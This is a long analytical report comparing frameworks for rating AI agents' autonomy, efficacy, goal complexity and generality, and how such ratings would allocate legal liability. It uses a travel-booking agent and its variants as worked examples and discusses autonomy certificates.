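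The Act is a carefully designed model for agents, but it is untested. Interface warned in its 2025 brief that there was little evidence on whether the Act would protect users, compensate victims quickly or give companies the right incentives. The London service has not provided that evidence, because it doesn't use the liability rules in question.

### Limits that Interface accepts

The main problem with tying liability to control is moral hazard. If users are less liable when they have less control, a careless user can reduce their liability by choosing the most autonomous agent available and not watching it. Interface therefore wants level 5 users to keep some liability. They would still have to take care in choosing an agent and deciding to use it. This is sensible, but it weakens the link between level and liability, because users control the decision to use an agent at every level.

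Developers have an opposite incentive. Interface expects stricter standards for level 5 to encourage them to build level 3 or 4 agents with control points, such as user approval for payments, and treats this mainly as a benefit. It could make agents safer. But a developer could also add an approval button mainly to shift liability, even if users have no practical way to check what they approve. Courts could not rely on the level alone and would have to look at whether the approval gave the user real control.

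Cars will also have an authorisation regime, but agents have nothing similar. Once the Act is in force, someone who uses an authorised car can rely on the government having judged it safe in particular places, while someone choosing an agent has to rely largely on what its developer discloses. Interface concludes that users need to choose agents more carefully and developers need to provide clear information about what their agents can do and how safe they are. It leaves open whether level 5 agents should need authorisation for some high-risk uses.

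There is also no agreed way to measure an agent's level. A test would have to cover the agent's abilities across many tasks, the tools and limits it works with, and how people interact with it. Until one exists, one expert witness could rate an agent at level 3 and another could rate it at level 4, and under the main text's rule the choice between those ratings could determine who pays.

Interface also considers whether stricter liability would discourage new products, especially from small firms. It finds little conclusive evidence and notes that liability could instead lead developers to invest in safety features.

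Courts may not need autonomy levels. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law needs specific refinements for AI agents but no fundamental overhaul. He suggests, for example, treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A claim based on such a defect would depend on what was wrong with the product, whatever its level of autonomy. Interface agrees that tort law already covers AI in principle, and differs from Herbosch more on whether a court gains much by classifying the agent before it looks at the facts.

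### Agents that do not fit a level

A single level works well if generality, control and environment access rise together. Interface has some historical grounds for expecting this. Earlier agents did simple tasks, such as controlling smart appliances, through pre-approved connections and websites, while newer ones can handle more tasks and work in open environments. Generality and access are also linked in practice, because an agent with more tools can usually do more kinds of task.

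But developers can set the three factors separately. If each can be low, medium or high, there are 27 combinations, and five levels that each describe one combination leave out 22. Some of those may be rare, but it's easy to think of useful agents among them.

Suppose an agent searches the open web for counterfeit copies of one company's shoes. It runs continuously without being told when to act, decides which listings look suspicious, and sends removal requests to the marketplaces without approval. Its one narrow task suggests level 1 or 2, but its lack of human control and its access to the open web suggest level 5. If it gets an honest seller's listing removed, the low rating suggests that the shoe company using the agent is liable, while the high rating suggests that the developer is.

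A general research agent might run on a computer with no internet connection. It analyses data, writes programs and drafts reports, and it chooses its own projects from a company's files. Its broad goals and its freedom from the user suggest level 4 or 5, but it has the lowest possible access. The main reason for strict liability at level 5 doesn't apply, because the agent can't affect anyone outside until a person uses its work.

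Interface gives no rule for combining the factors in either case. The table shows the results three simple rules would give if each factor were scored from 1 to 5. Both the scores and the rules are this report's own.

| | Counterfeit finder | Closed research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | 1 | 5 |
| Control by the system | 5 | 5 |
| Environment access | 5 | 1 |
| **Level from the highest score** | 5 | 5 |
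| **Level from the lowest score** | 1 | 1 |
| **Level from the average** | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Each rule gives both agents the same level, although only one can harm strangers directly. Any rule that treats the three factors alike will do the same, because the two agents have the same scores in a different order. Giving the factors different weights would separate the agents, but someone would have to justify the weights.

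It is hard to find one right set of weights because the factors matter for different legal reasons. Control helps show who could have prevented the harm. Generality affects how easy the harm was to foresee. The developer of the counterfeit finder should expect it to misidentify some shoes, but the developer of a general agent can't list everything that might go wrong. Environment access affects who could get hurt and how badly. A court deciding who should have been watching the agent would give control the most weight, while a legislature considering strict liability should give more weight to access.

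Other researchers avoid the problem by separating the properties. Feng and colleagues hold capabilities and environment fixed when they discuss an agent's autonomy. In *Position*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues treat autonomy, complexity and adaptability as distinct, and use them to connect technical research with categories of foreseeable harm. Three of the four people who wrote Interface's brief also worked on *Position*, so they evidently don't think liability always requires a single level.

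Using a single level is easier to defend because Interface presents its liability rules only as "rules of thumb" and a judge can always look past the level to the facts. But insurers and developers have to make decisions before there is a court case. They would benefit most from a simple category, and would also be the most exposed if an unusual agent could fall into either of two categories with opposite consequences.

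### The travel agent's level

The ratings below are the author's own, based on Interface's descriptions.

| Version | Generality | Control | Environment access | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One kind of task, with a loosely stated goal | User starts the task and approves the payment; agent chooses the method | Open web, can book and pay | 3 |
| A: copied sites | Same as the original | Same as the original | Closed | 2 |
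| B: no approval | Same as the original | User only starts the task | Open web, can book and pay | 4 |
| C: search only | One narrow task | User only starts the search | Open web, read only | 2 |

The original agent could also be rated level 4. Interface mentions payment approval as a feature of both level 3 and level 4 agents, and access to the open web raises the rating. Level 3 fits slightly better because the agent only arranges travel. Under the main text's rule, this close decision determines whether most of the liability stays with the user.

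Variant A is a level lower because its environment is closed, though the rating has little legal importance when the money is fake. Variant C's rating assumes that an agent that can only read the web has less access than one that can also make bookings. Interface does not state this assumption, and it distinguishes closed systems, limited domains and open environments, but not reading web pages from changing anything on them. If both kinds of web access count the same, variant C has as much access as the original and might belong at level 3.

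The gap between the original and variant B seems fair for an ordinary mistake such as a wrong date, because only the original's user could catch it before paying. In both cases, however, the person who loses money is probably the user, whose contract with the developer may matter more than tort law.

Tort law matters more when someone else loses money. Suppose the agent reserves rooms at ten small hotels that take no payment in advance, then cancels nine of the reservations on the last evening, too late for the hotels to fill the rooms. The original agent needs approval only for payments, so its user had no more chance to prevent this than variant B's user did. The levels would still assign most of the liability to the original agent's user but shift it towards the developer for variant B. Looking at who controlled the reservations gives the same answer for both versions, because the developer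 could have prevented the loss by limiting how many rooms the orchestration code lets the agent hold at once.

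## Separate scores for autonomy, impact, goals and generality

In an April 2025 paper, Kasirzadeh (Carnegie Mellon University) and Gabriel (Google DeepMind) give an agent separate scores from 0 to 5 for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They don't assign an overall level, so they don't have to decide how to combine the factors. The four scores make up an "agentic profile", which they draw as a four-cornered shape, much like INSYTE's radar chart. *Nature* published the framework in August 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (凤凰网, 2026).

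The paper chose the four properties by comparing seven definitions of an agent, the oldest from a 1995 textbook. Autonomy, efficacy and goals appear in all seven. Generality does not, but the paper includes it because it helps to forecast an agent's effects. Autonomy corresponds roughly to control, and efficacy to environment access. Efficacy here means how much the agent can change, rather than the usual sense of how well it works, so a program can be excellent at its job and still have low efficacy.

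### Autonomy

The autonomy scale is adapted from the SAE levels for cars. The "principal" is whoever directs the agent, usually a person but sometimes another AI system.

| Score | What the system can do alone | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 | Nothing | Dictates every action |
| A.1 | One automated task | Directly oversees everything else |
| A.2 | A range of tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
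| A.3 | Most tasks | Gives input on critical decisions |
| A.4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5 | All tasks | Nothing |

For AI agents, A.3 improves on the SAE levels because it covers a user who leaves most of the work to the agent but makes the important decisions. This fits the travel agent's approval requirement well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not treat A.5 as a goal, except perhaps for a fully contained system with robust alignment and very limited capabilities.

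The levels also depend on the number of tasks, so generality still affects the autonomy score. AlphaGo could seem to fit A.1 because it does only one thing, or A.5 because it chooses every move without help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. That score makes sense only if "tasks" means the parts of a Go match. Counting Go as a single task would give AlphaGo a much lower score.

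The word "can" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to ability or permission. Suppose a model could pay for a flight on its own but its orchestration code stops it. The agent is at A.4 if the score measures ability and at A.3 if it measures permission. Lassiter and Bent, whose September 2026 survey contains the most direct published criticism of the framework, say that this autonomy scale relies on capability. They contrast it with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice.

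Researchers disagree about whether to rate an agent as configured or by what its design makes possible. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, holds that autonomy depends on how developers configure a system, not on which tools it has. *Agent-initiated socio-technical reconfiguration*, which classifies agents by how much of their own setup they can change, rates what the design makes possible. It compares a restricted agent to an employee who has full administrator access but is limited by policy to everyday tasks. The argument for rating the design is that nobody can guarantee the restrictions will hold.

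The choice between measuring permission and measuring ability matters because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the strength of oversight to match the autonomy score. If the score measures permission, an approval requirement lowers it, and a developer could use the lower score to argue for less oversight, including removing the approval requirement. Measuring ability avoids this problem, but then the score does not show whether the user gets a chance to stop a payment.

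### The efficacy matrix

An agent's efficacy score depends on how much it can change and on where it acts. A financial adviser that only recommends trades scores lower than one that executes trades worth millions.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish four degrees of causal impact. An observation-only agent cannot change its environment. An agent with constrained impact can take only a few actions or weak ones, and its effects are usually local and temporary. An agent with intermediate impact can make substantial, lasting changes, and one with comprehensive impact has close to full control of its environment.

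They also distinguish three kinds of environment. A simulated environment has strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people, who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly and may do things that nobody can undo. Crossing impact with environment gives the efficacy score:

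| Environment | No impact (only observes) | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the zeros, every score in the matrix fits a simple sum, although the paper does not present it as one:

efficacy = impact (constrained 1, intermediate 2, comprehensive 3) + environment (simulated 0, mediated 1, physical 2)

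A robot vacuum cleaner has constrained impact because it only moves around one home and picks up dirt. It works in a physical environment, so its score is 1 + 2, or E.3. A hospital system that recommends treatments might have intermediate impact, because a treatment can permanently change a patient's health. Its environment is mediated because a doctor has to act on the recommendation, so its score is 2 + 1, also E.3.

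Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think such ties show that an environment can amplify even limited capabilities. But they also want the score to indicate risk, which makes the tie harder to defend. A faulty vacuum cleaner might scratch a table, while bad treatment advice could kill a patient if the doctor missed the mistake. The matrix also gives E.3 to a program with complete control over a simulated city, even if its operators can reset the city at any time.

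The paper describes the scores as heuristics and notes that the weights may need to change for particular uses. It suggests that speed, scale and reversibility could be added.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a quantity that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005 to measure how far an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. On a scale from 0 to 1, impact would be constrained above 0 and below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive above 0.67.

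Measuring empowerment would be more precise than a verbal description, but it misses effects that never get back to the agent. If an agent sends a damaging email to a stranger and never sees a reply, it has had little influence on its own future inputs, so its empowerment could be low even though the harm is serious.

### Paying on a live website

The three environments leave out much of what current agents do. For example, when variant B of the travel agent pays for a flight, the environment is not mediated, since no person passes the payment on. It is not physical, since the agent doesn't handle a tangible object, and it is not simulated, since the website is real.

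The financial agent that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use to introduce efficacy falls into the same gap, because it trades through software with no human intermediary. They come closest to addressing the problem when they rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model that could operate a browser. They give it E.3, saying that it acts mainly in a mediated environment but can affect the world more directly by calling other software. They do not say which cell of the matrix this score comes from.

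A doctor or user matters in a mediated environment because they can reject the agent's output. Airline staff don't normally review a booking to decide whether the customer wanted it, so a flight booking isn't mediated just because staff eventually have to fly the plane. If it were, almost everything an agent does online would be mediated, including a fraudulent bank transfer.

The paper's criteria are whether changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and what they mean for others. These criteria suggest that a payment belongs close to the physical environments. Buying a non-refundable ticket, for example, creates a lasting booking, spends money that can't be recovered, and may take a seat from another passenger.

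Adding a fourth row for digital environments, where an agent acts directly through software, would fix this. Other researchers already make this distinction. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews agents in digital, social, virtual and physical environments. *Embodied Web Agents* describes most agents as working either with online information or in the physical world, but not both.

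If the new row counted for 2, like the physical one, a small purchase would get E.3 and large-scale trading would get E.4. Those scores seem reasonable, but editing a draft in a shared folder would also get at least E.3. No fixed number suits every digital action, because some are easy to undo and others are permanent. A better fix would score reversibility and effects on other people directly, and use the type of environment only as a first guess.

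The efficacy score would also need a rule for agents that act in several ways. The most cautious rule would rate the most consequential action the agent has the tools to take. User approval should not affect this score. Otherwise, a payment that needs approval would count as mediated, and the same safeguard would lower both the autonomy and efficacy scores.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix also omits the number of users, although they say that an agent's efficacy rises dramatically when a company builds it into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

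### Goal complexity and generality

Goal complexity concerns the structure of what an agent is trying to achieve, while generality concerns how many fields it can work in.

| Score | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal, so not an agent | Cannot do a task in any field |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | One goal that takes a more complex series of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
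| 3 | Breaks a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several fields that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Balances and orders many subgoals, some of them difficult | Most fields of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Also creates its own goals without limit and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a complex goal to a maze, which gets harder with more steps, more choices at each junction and more things to do in parallel. They suggest measuring complexity by the length of the plan, compared with what a person would need for the same task. A goal is also more complex if it involves trade-offs, as when a search drone has to cover as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards.

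Their footnotes link the levels to classes from computational complexity theory, with GC.1 corresponding to problems that a computer can solve efficiently. This is less useful for rating agents, because such classes describe how quickly the work grows as a type of problem gets larger, not how hard it is to plan one particular trip.

The top level, GC.5, covers both creating new goals without limit, which is far beyond what most users want from an agent, and interpreting vague requests, which is routine. An agent does not belong at GC.5 just because it can handle vague requests well, such as "Find me somewhere nice to stay".

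AlphaGo pursues a very hard goal in one narrow field, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate it low on both goal complexity (GC.2) and generality (G.1). They note that Go has more possible variations than there are atoms in the universe. AlphaGo needs a complex series of moves to win, but it has only one goal, which is to maximise its chance of winning. Their goal complexity scale therefore measures how a goal divides into parts more than how hard it is to reach.

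This does not fit their maze comparison very well, because Go has a huge number of choices at every junction, and elsewhere in the paper they credit goal complexity with making superhuman play possible. A literal reading of the maze could put AlphaGo at GC.4, which would make it the clear example of a complex goal and low generality that it first appears to be.

Waymo's robotaxi gets GC.4 for goal complexity because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules, but only G.2 for generality because all of this is part of driving. ChatGPT-3.5 gets GC.3 and G.3. A combined score could not show both that the robotaxi has more complex goals and that the chatbot is more general.

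Separating goal complexity from generality also has practical uses. Goal complexity affects how hard an agent is to check. A tester can compare an agent's document summaries with human-written ones, but a long plan with many trade-offs may be too hard for a person to judge directly. Generality affects which rules should apply. Transport law can cover an agent that only drives, but an agent that gives medical advice, writes software and manages money may need rules that cover several fields.

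### What counts as mastery

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel developed their generality scale partly in response to a 2023 taxonomy of artificial general intelligence by Morris and colleagues, which has only two categories of generality, narrow and general. The new scale is more detailed, with five levels above zero. But Morris and colleagues also rate performance separately, by comparing a system with skilled adults, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-property profile has no such score.

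The lower generality levels require "mastery" of a task. Lassiter and Bent object that the paper never defines the term. They suggest borrowing a definition from behavioural research, where mastery usually means reaching a set percentage of correct answers a set number of times. For an AI travel agent, this might mean 95% correct bookings in each of three test runs.

Without a definition, two assessors could disagree about whether an agent that books flights well and hotels badly has mastered one task or two. The missing performance score also matters to buyers, because an agent that books the wrong date once in a thousand trips could have the same profile as one that does so once in twenty.

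### The four published profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo robotaxi | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

These ratings were made in 2025 and cover older systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT-3.5 in 2022, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The profiles illustrate the method but don't indicate how current agents would score.

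AlphaGo gets E.1 because it acts on a simulated board and can affect only the outcome of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 even though it cannot act online, because its answers influence what people think and do. By that reasoning, any system whose output a person reads could count as having at least constrained impact in a mediated environment, which makes E.0 almost irrelevant to language models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores one point higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality. The paper attributes the higher efficacy to tools and the higher goal complexity to better reasoning. But the two systems use different models and different tools, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed. Rating one model with and without tools would better isolate the effect of the tools.

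### What a profile gains and loses

Separate scores would clearly distinguish the counterfeit finder from the closed research agent, which no simple rule for combining Interface's factors could do. The counterfeit finder would have low generality and a direct effect on outsiders, while the research agent would have high generality and affect outsiders only through the people who use its reports.

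Separate scores also help researchers study one property at a time. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments on how people assign causal responsibility when an AI system is involved. The experiments vary the system's autonomy but keep its efficacy, goal complexity and generality the same. A single combined level would not show which property had changed.

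Practitioners have similar complaints about single scales. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* that a single scale was a fairly good proxy for risk in early 2026 but cannot describe the skill of running many agents at once. The four-property profile has no score for that skill either.

The main drawback of separate scores is that a regulator still needs a cut-off. Some duties can follow from a single property. For instance, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for agents at A.1, and continuous monitoring with a way to override the agent for those at A.4. But they do not say what should happen at A.2 or A.3, or how to combine the four scores.

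Which of the four systems with published profiles would need a licence depends on the rule. Requiring a licence at A.4 or above would cover only Waymo. Requiring one at G.3 or above would cover both language model systems but not Waymo. Requiring one for any score of 4 would cover Waymo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Adding the scores gives 7 for AlphaGo, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5, 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for Waymo. A total turns the profile back into a single level and gives a move from one board game to several the same weight as a move from A.3 to A.4.

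Profiles can also go out of date. Adding memory can raise goal complexity by letting an agent follow a plan for longer, and new tools can quickly raise efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask at what point a modified agent becomes a different one, and they recommend regularly reassessing each deployment. For a licence to remain useful, the developer would have to report changes to tools and permissions as well as new models.

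*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) uses the framework's four properties to describe agents built on language models. This adoption does not show that the scores are reliable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not report testing whether independent assessors would give an agent the same profile, and they say that developing good measures will take much more work.

### Other ways to divide the properties

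In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) proposes a five-part profile: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (keeping track of the situation over time). Each part has three levels: threshold, intermediate and advanced. Bent is also one of the two critics who object that "mastery" is undefined.

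The only cut-off in her scheme separates agents from other systems. To count as an agent, a system must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps and keep track of the environment's state. This excludes basic chatbots but does not help a regulator decide which agents need a licence.

Bent recognises digital environments, but she rates how sophisticated an agent's interaction is, not how much damage it could do. For environmental interaction, she rates the characters in Smallville, a simulated town run by language models, as intermediate to advanced, and a personal assistant that books real travel as only intermediate. In the efficacy matrix, the Smallville characters would probably score lower than the assistant, because their actions affect nothing outside the simulation.

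She also considers the objection that a few dimensions oversimplify complex systems, and replies that researchers can add more. They can, but each added dimension makes it harder to use a profile to make a decision.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) instead merges two of the properties. It defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex task the agent completes from start to finish with a success rate above a chosen threshold. This definition is much easier to test than a verbal scale, and it accounts for reliability, which the four-property profile leaves out. But it measures only ability, so an agent's level could stay the same if developers added a requirement for user approval and users always gave it.

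### The travel agent's profile

The author assigned the ratings below. The fourth column uses a corrected matrix in which direct digital action counts for 2, the same as physical action, and user approval does not affect efficacy.

| Version | Autonomy | Efficacy, published matrix | Efficacy, repaired matrix | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A.3 | E.2 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.2 |
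| A: copied sites | A.3 | E.1 | E.1 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| B: no approval | A.4 | E.2 or E.3 | E.3 | GC.3 | G.2 |
| C: search only | A.1 | E.2 | E.2 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The original agent gets GC.3 because it divides the trip into two main subgoals, a flight and a hotel. Two is hardly the "many" that GC.4 requires, though one could argue for GC.4 because the flight and hotel have to fit the same budget and dates. All versions have constrained impact because they arrange one trip at a time.

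Under the published matrix, the original agent is rated E.2 because the user's approval counts as human mediation. This rating does not account for the hotel rooms the agent can reserve without payment or approval. Under the repaired matrix, the original agent and variant B have the same efficacy, so the approval requirement affects only the autonomy score.

Variants A and C were both at level 2 on Interface's scale, but their profiles are quite different. Variant A can do everything the original can, but in an environment where mistakes don't matter. Variant C works on the real web but does much less. It gets A.1 for autonomy on the assumption that searching is one task within the larger job of arranging a trip. If it were scored like AlphaGo, which gets A.3 for doing one thing well, its autonomy score would be two points higher.

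If a regulator required extra safeguards for any agent with at least A.4 and E.3, the rule would cover only variant B under the repaired matrix. Under the published matrix, variant B's developer could argue that the airline's staff make the environment mediated. That would lower the score to E.2 and exempt the only variant that spends money unchecked.

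## Five levels based only on the user's role

Unlike Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who score autonomy alongside three other properties, Feng and colleagues rate autonomy alone. In their essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they hold an agent's model, tools and environment fixed and rate the agent by the role its developers leave for the user. The same agent can therefore be at any of five levels without a change in its abilities.

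### The five roles

| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user can step in | What the agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | User | Directs the work throughout | Permission for any action the user did not request |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent together | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any point | Which tasks the user wants to keep, and what to do about obstacles |
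| 3 | Consultant | Agent, with comments from the user | Pauses the agent and requests changes | The user's preferences and expert knowledge |
| 4 | Approver | Agent | Approves or rejects what the agent submits, and can set conditions in advance | Approval for consequential actions, and help with problems it cannot solve |
| 5 | Observer | Agent | Emergency off-switch only | Nothing |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the levels with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. At every level, the user asks the agent to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

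A user in the operator role does the planning and much of the work. For example, the user decides to search the web first and look at datasets later, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code.

When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user gives the agent the reading but keeps the data analysis. When the agent reaches a paywalled article, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take the work back.

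A user in the consultant role may have no way to take over. The agent does most of the work, but it asks the user to comment on its plan and say which areas of the literature to explore further. If the user wants to settle the research questions before looking at any numbers, the agent rewrites the plan.

The agent shows an approver its plan only for information. It chooses its own datasets and asks the user for things like a password. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed format and asks the user to confirm it. A level 3 agent would instead ask what the user wants from the report.

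An observer gets a finished report. They can read the activity logs and switch the agent off, but cannot correct it while it works.

Moving from level 4 to level 5 removes any channel for the user's input, so an agent that never asks anything but accepts a message halfway through a task does not strictly qualify as level 5. Feng and colleagues give two research systems as examples of level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which carries out machine learning research.

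A higher level is not necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend level 1 for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They think level 5 may be justified where human intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect anything outside it. The environment can therefore affect which level is wise, although the rating depends only on the user's role.

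Staufer and colleagues use the levels to classify the products in their index, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent's tools largely determine its agency. The calculator agent from the first section has one tool and no supervision, so it has low agency and high autonomy. The agent that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

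A developer can therefore make an agent safer by lowering either its agency or its autonomy. With a travel-booking agent, the developer could lower agency by removing the payment tool, or lower autonomy by requiring approval for each payment.

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the five autonomy levels and add five levels of agency:

1. The agent works only with text that the user supplies.
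2. It has safe local tools but no access to external systems.
3. It can read external sources but not change them.
4. It can make external changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft.
5. It can make external changes that are costly to undo, such as a payment.

Safin and Balta count reversibility as part of agency, because a user's approval does not make a payment easier to reverse. This avoids the problem in the efficacy matrix, where a single approval could lower two scores.

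Safin and Balta disagree with Feng and colleagues about whether the two properties are independent. They argue that developers should limit what an agent can do when it works alone, because people catch fewer of its mistakes. In their example, an agent that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard can run alone because it cannot change any official record. They consider an agent that files contracts without approval the hardest kind to deploy.

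This is good advice, but it doesn't show that autonomy and agency are the same property or that one determines the other. A developer can still build an agent that files contracts unsupervised, and scoring autonomy and agency separately would make that danger easy to see. Safin and Balta also present their curves of equally workable combinations as a sketch, without supporting data.

### Whether capability limits autonomy

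Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, link autonomy much more closely to capability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that is at least as capable as people at most tasks. The Google DeepMind paper is the 2023 taxonomy that divides systems into narrow and general. Its five performance levels for AI are:

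- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
- **Expert:** at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Exceptional:** at or above the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone

AlphaGo is an exceptional narrow system. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as an emerging general system because it was competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most tasks.

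A second scale covers autonomy, and the paper predicts which capabilities will "unlock" each level:

| Autonomy level | What the AI does | Possible with | Likely with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Nothing | – | – |
| 1: Tool | Automates small parts of a task that a person controls | Emerging narrow AI | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | Plays a substantial role, but only when a person calls on it | Competent narrow AI | Expert narrow or emerging general AI |
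| 3: Collaborator | Works with a person as an equal | Emerging general AI | Expert narrow or competent general AI |
| 4: Expert | Leads, with guidance from a person | Exceptional narrow AI | Expert general AI |
| 5: Agent | Works fully autonomously | – | Exceptional general AI or superintelligence |

The role names can be confusing. In this scheme, a "consultant" is an AI that a person consults, while in the scheme by Feng and colleagues it is a person whom the AI consults.

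There is a good case for including capability. Removing the approval step from an unreliable agent raises its level under Feng and colleagues' scheme, although the agent is no better at doing the job alone. People are unlikely to keep using an agent that makes serious mistakes whenever it is unsupervised. Morris and colleagues also think the higher levels may require particular skills, such as recognising when to ask for help. Even their level 5 agent can recognise when to consult people, which Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent has no way to do.

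The case for leaving capability out is that the developer decides whether to include an approval step, however capable the model is. The research example shows how one model could support all five roles. Morris and colleagues' table also has no obvious place for the calculator agent, which is narrow but needs no supervision, because the table lists only general systems at the top autonomy level. Their own paper suggests that a fully self-driving car would probably be a narrow AI, which is hard to reconcile with the table.

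The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Morris and colleagues say that capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't determine it, and that designers may reasonably choose less autonomy than capability allows. They even defend using no AI in some cases, such as teaching someone to drive. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an autonomy rating needs a ceiling based on capability.

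A ceiling makes sense in principle, but the table can't yet be used to set one, because the unlocking levels are predictions and the paper doesn't offer a benchmark for measuring general capability. One entry, from 2023, describes autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked", but agents such as Booking.com's Lola can now book trips. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes a more detailed list of cognitive abilities to measure, and says existing efforts still lack robust comparisons with human performance.

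*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise in which each system gets both a capability level and an allowed autonomy level. The framework was written at the oil company ExxonMobil. The capability level sets the highest autonomy the company may allow, and the company chooses a level up to that limit by considering risk, reversibility and who would be accountable. The paper compares this to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to get approval.

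Zheng and colleagues criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no way to assess an agent's capabilities or the consequences of giving it more autonomy. But their own limit can be too strict. A system at the lowest capability level may act only when a person calls on it, which would rule out a simple calculator running in the background, even though they say elsewhere that a less capable system can have more freedom if its scope is tight enough.

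### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest using their levels in autonomy certificates. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and its environment. A government institute, a non-profit or a company could issue it.

To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at a stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

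The certificate would help testers decide what to examine. They might test a level 4 or 5 agent mainly on long-term planning, and a level 2 or 3 agent mainly on how it decides when to ask for help. The certificate would also help developers combine agents. For example, a team of only level 1 agents would get nothing done, because every agent would be waiting for instructions.

A low autonomy level would not prove that an agent was safe. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money on its own. A level 5 agent crosses the threshold for concern, while a level 4 agent stays below it because it needs one approval from a user. If the user would readily give that approval, the two agents carry similar risks.

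Changing the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate. For instance, a new tool for editing a database creates situations in which the agent may need approval, and moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates tasks for it and the user to divide. If the certificate is no longer valid, the developer would have to apply again, though a minor change might get a quicker review.

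The environment is therefore still a condition of the rating. A certificate would read "level 4 with these tools in this environment", much like an operational design domain for a car. If a developer moved variant A of the travel agent from copied websites to live ones, they would need to renew the certificate even though the user's role stayed the same.

This is hard to apply to the open web, where other people keep changing the environment. An airline can redesign its checkout page or add a chatbot without telling the developer of a travel-booking agent. An issuer would have to specify which changes void the certificate. If all of them did, it would rarely be valid, and if none did, it could remain valid after the conditions in the original tests had disappeared.

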